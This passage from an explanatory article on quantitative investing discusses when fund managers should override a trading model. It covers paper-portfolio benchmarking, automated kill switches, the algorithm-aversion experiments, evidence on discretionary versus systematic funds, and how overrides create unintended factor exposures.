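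Banks use similar adjustments, called overlays. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, lists overlays as one possible response when a model no longer performs as expected. It also recommends that banks document, justify and evaluate the adjustments they make when customizing a vendor's model.

### Comparing the result with an untouched portfolio

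To find out whether overrides help, the fund runs a paper portfolio that follows the approved model without them. The fund has to deduct realistic trading costs from the paper portfolio's returns, or they will look better than they are. It must also keep the paper portfolio running after the override ends, because the real and paper holdings take time to converge.

When people cut risk, the fund needs a second paper portfolio, with every position scaled down so that the total risk matches the real fund's. Suppose the untouched portfolio loses 4% in a month, the scaled-down one 2% and the real fund 2.6%. Cutting risk saved 2 percentage points, but the choice of what to sell cost 0.6. Without the second portfolio, the manager would see only that the real fund lost 1.4 points less than the untouched one, and would probably attribute that to a good choice of stocks.

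Measuring skill this way takes a long time. If the monthly difference between the real and untouched portfolios has a standard deviation of 0.5%, a true benefit of 0.05% a month would take about 400 months to reach a $t$-statistic of 2. Recording every decision separately helps somewhat. With 60 independent changes to single stocks, and 20-day relative returns with a standard deviation of 10%, the average has a standard error of 1.3%, which is small enough to detect large errors of judgment but not small ones.

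Few funds seem to keep such records. CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (2022) observed that quantitative managers test their algorithms thoroughly but tend to examine their own decisions less rigorously.

### Emergency shutdown

A fund can also automate the decision to stop. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a kill switch in the path orders take to the market. If leverage or losses pass a threshold, the switch blocks new positions or starts reducing existing ones. The argument for automation is that the person who would otherwise decide, in the middle of a panic, often has the most to lose from admitting the strategy is wrong.

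The threshold determines how useful the switch is. A healthy fund with an expected return of 5% a year and a volatility of 5% has about a 9% chance of falling 5% below its starting value during the year. If a missing risk factor raises the true volatility to 11.8%, as in the 500-stock example, the chance is about 55%. Hitting a 5% stop is therefore some evidence of a problem with the model, though the stop will sometimes halt a good one.

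Stopping new orders and selling the holdings should be separate commands. Stopping orders is clearly right if bad data or a bug is producing them, but selling automatically is much riskier. The fund's $3 million in the thinly traded stock Fir would take 15 days to sell at a normal pace, and a program that had to sell it in one day would push the price down. Other funds with similar thresholds may be selling at the same time, as they were in China in February 2024. Keeping the holdings without trading isn't safe for long either, because LF-27 predicts only the next day's return. After a week, the fund carries the same kind of risk with hardly any forecast to justify it.

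### Experiments on distrust and adjustment

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines what people do after seeing a model make mistakes. Participants predicted how well business-school applicants had done after admission or, in other experiments, how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model was available and was better at both tasks. Its forecasts for the students had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts.

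Before choosing which forecasts would determine their bonus, some participants saw the model's results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. In all four experiments that varied this, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform them. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants who saw neither set of results and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors reduced people's confidence in themselves much less.

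A portfolio manager has far more chances to lose patience, because even a useful signal is wrong about almost half of its stocks. But trading signals do stop working, whereas the relationship between an application and later success was stable in the experiment. A manager who loses confidence after a series of errors may therefore be right.

In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and let some of them adjust a model's forecasts. When participants could use the forecasts only unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered: 68% to 71% chose the model with limits of 2, 5 or 10 percentiles, compared with 47% when they could change nothing.

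A third experiment compared accuracy after people had received feedback and chosen a method.

| Chosen method | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model only | 18.2 |

Different people chose each method, which could explain some of the gap. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and the groups offered limited changes did better. The lesson for a fund is to allow adjustments but keep them small. Small adjustments may not improve the forecasts, but they can keep a manager from abandoning the model. Dietvorst and colleagues add that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, and they suggest repeating the work with professionals.

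Research on public-sector algorithms also casts doubt on human judgment. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews studies in which people were usually wrong about when and how to depart from an algorithm's advice. For instance, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

### Whether fund managers improve on their models

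The evidence from investing is thinner. The investor Joel Greenblatt built a stock-picking formula, and he and his partner then removed the companies they believed were cheap for good reason. According to The Irrelevant Investor, their picks did worse than the formula. They rejected one drug company because its main product was about to lose patent protection, and the stock doubled in six months. Patent expiry dates are public, so the share price probably reflected this one already. A person who overrides a model needs a fact that neither the model nor the price reflects.

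*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) added human analysts' recommendations to a language model's selection of stocks. The best Sharpe ratio was 0.37 with the analysts and 0.61 without them. But the analysts helped in portfolios that balanced expected return against variance, raising the ratio in one of them from 0.11 to 0.26. The paper tested combining two sources of advice, not overruling a model on a particular day, and the best ratio out of many depends partly on luck.

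In Institutional Investor's *Did the Model Do Anything Stupid*, Michael Hunstad of Northern Trust Asset Management credited portfolio managers' interventions with a third of the excess return of a 25-year-old small-company fund, though his firm employs those managers. As an example of when intervention is useful, he cited the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes. An override makes sense in such a case because a model trained on historical data would take time to register the event.

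Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance Technologies, took the opposite position. Alpha Architect (2014) quotes him as saying that the firm decided by 1998 to follow its models completely, however clever or stupid their trades looked. The firm's success makes this persuasive, but only for models as good as its own. More recently, Renaissance was considering changes to parts of its models after meme-stock volatility caused a sharp loss in one fund, according to *Renaissance Reconsiders Its “Ignore the Noise” Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*. The fund rebounded the next month, so cutting its positions at the low would have meant missing part of the recovery. A firm can follow a model every day and still change it, if the change goes through testing and approval.

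Comparing hedge funds that follow rules with funds that rely on human judgment doesn't show what happens when a person overrules a model, because these are different kinds of fund. *Man vs. Machine*, by Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, made this comparison, and LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* gives the results for 1996 to 2014. Among stock funds, the yearly return left after adjusting for risk was 1.1% for systematic (rule-following) funds and 1.2% for discretionary ones. Among funds that bet on economies and whole markets, it was 4.9% and 1.6%. A Harvard study described by investingLive's *Bloomberg* (2026) doesn't show the effect of overruling a model either. In it, a machine-learning model predicted the direction of 71% of active funds' trades. The other 29% were more closely associated with outperformance, which suggests that some unusual decisions contain real information.

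### What managers did in the losses of 2026

Hedge fund managers cut risk several times in 2026, according to Hedgeweek. Leverage across hedge funds dropped to a 12-month low after systematic funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8% in late June and early July. In October, net leverage among Goldman Sachs's hedge-fund clients fell by 4.2 percentage points to 73.4%. In the first week of November, stock funds reduced risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade (*Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*).

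The early-November cuts probably helped at first, since hedge funds' losses continued later that month. But in China in 2024, funds that sold small-company stocks near the bottom missed a quick rebound. It's unclear how many of the 2026 cuts were overrides, because many systematic funds reduce positions automatically when volatility rises.

Cutting risk lowers a fund's expected return even when the model is working properly. If a fund expects to earn 5% a year and halves its positions for three months, it gives up about 0.6% of its capital in expected return. That cost may be reasonable when the bias statistic shows that the risk forecasts are wrong. It is harder to justify after a loss within the range that the risk model predicted.

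The October cuts were very uneven. Funds sold four times as much from existing long positions as they added in short sales, and technology stocks accounted for much of the selling. The funds bought healthcare and real estate and replaced some single stocks with index products. Reducing risk this way changes the mix of a fund's positions as well as their size.

### How an override creates a bet

Suppose LF-27's trader blocks ten purchases of $4 million each because the shares have become hard to trade, but lets all the short sales through. The fund is now net short by $40 million. If the ten companies are smaller than the rest, the fund also unintentionally leans toward large companies.

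Closing the positions that have lost most creates a momentum bet. Suppose a portfolio holds 100 long and 100 short positions of equal size and has no momentum exposure. After a bad month, the manager closes the ten long positions that have fallen most and the ten short positions that have risen most. If recent returns follow a normal distribution, the recent returns of the remaining long positions are on average 0.195 standard deviations above the market, and those of the remaining short positions are 0.195 below it. The portfolio now has a momentum exposure of 0.39, although the manager would have recorded every decision as "cut a losing position". For a factor like LF-27, which buys losers on purpose, the manager would also have removed many of its strongest forecasts.

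Vetoes made for unrelated reasons do much less harm than many vetoes made for the same reason. If a manager rejects a tenth of the positions at random, and the positions are independent and equally promising, the information ratio falls by about 5%.

The fund can prevent most of this by rerunning the optimizer after each override, with the blocked stock excluded and the exposure limits still in force. The optimizer then finds a replacement or reduces positions on the other side. The risk officer should also add up all active overrides once a week and run the score regression on the difference between the real and paper portfolios. If size or momentum explains much of that difference, the overrides have created a factor exposure, which should go through the same approval as any other.
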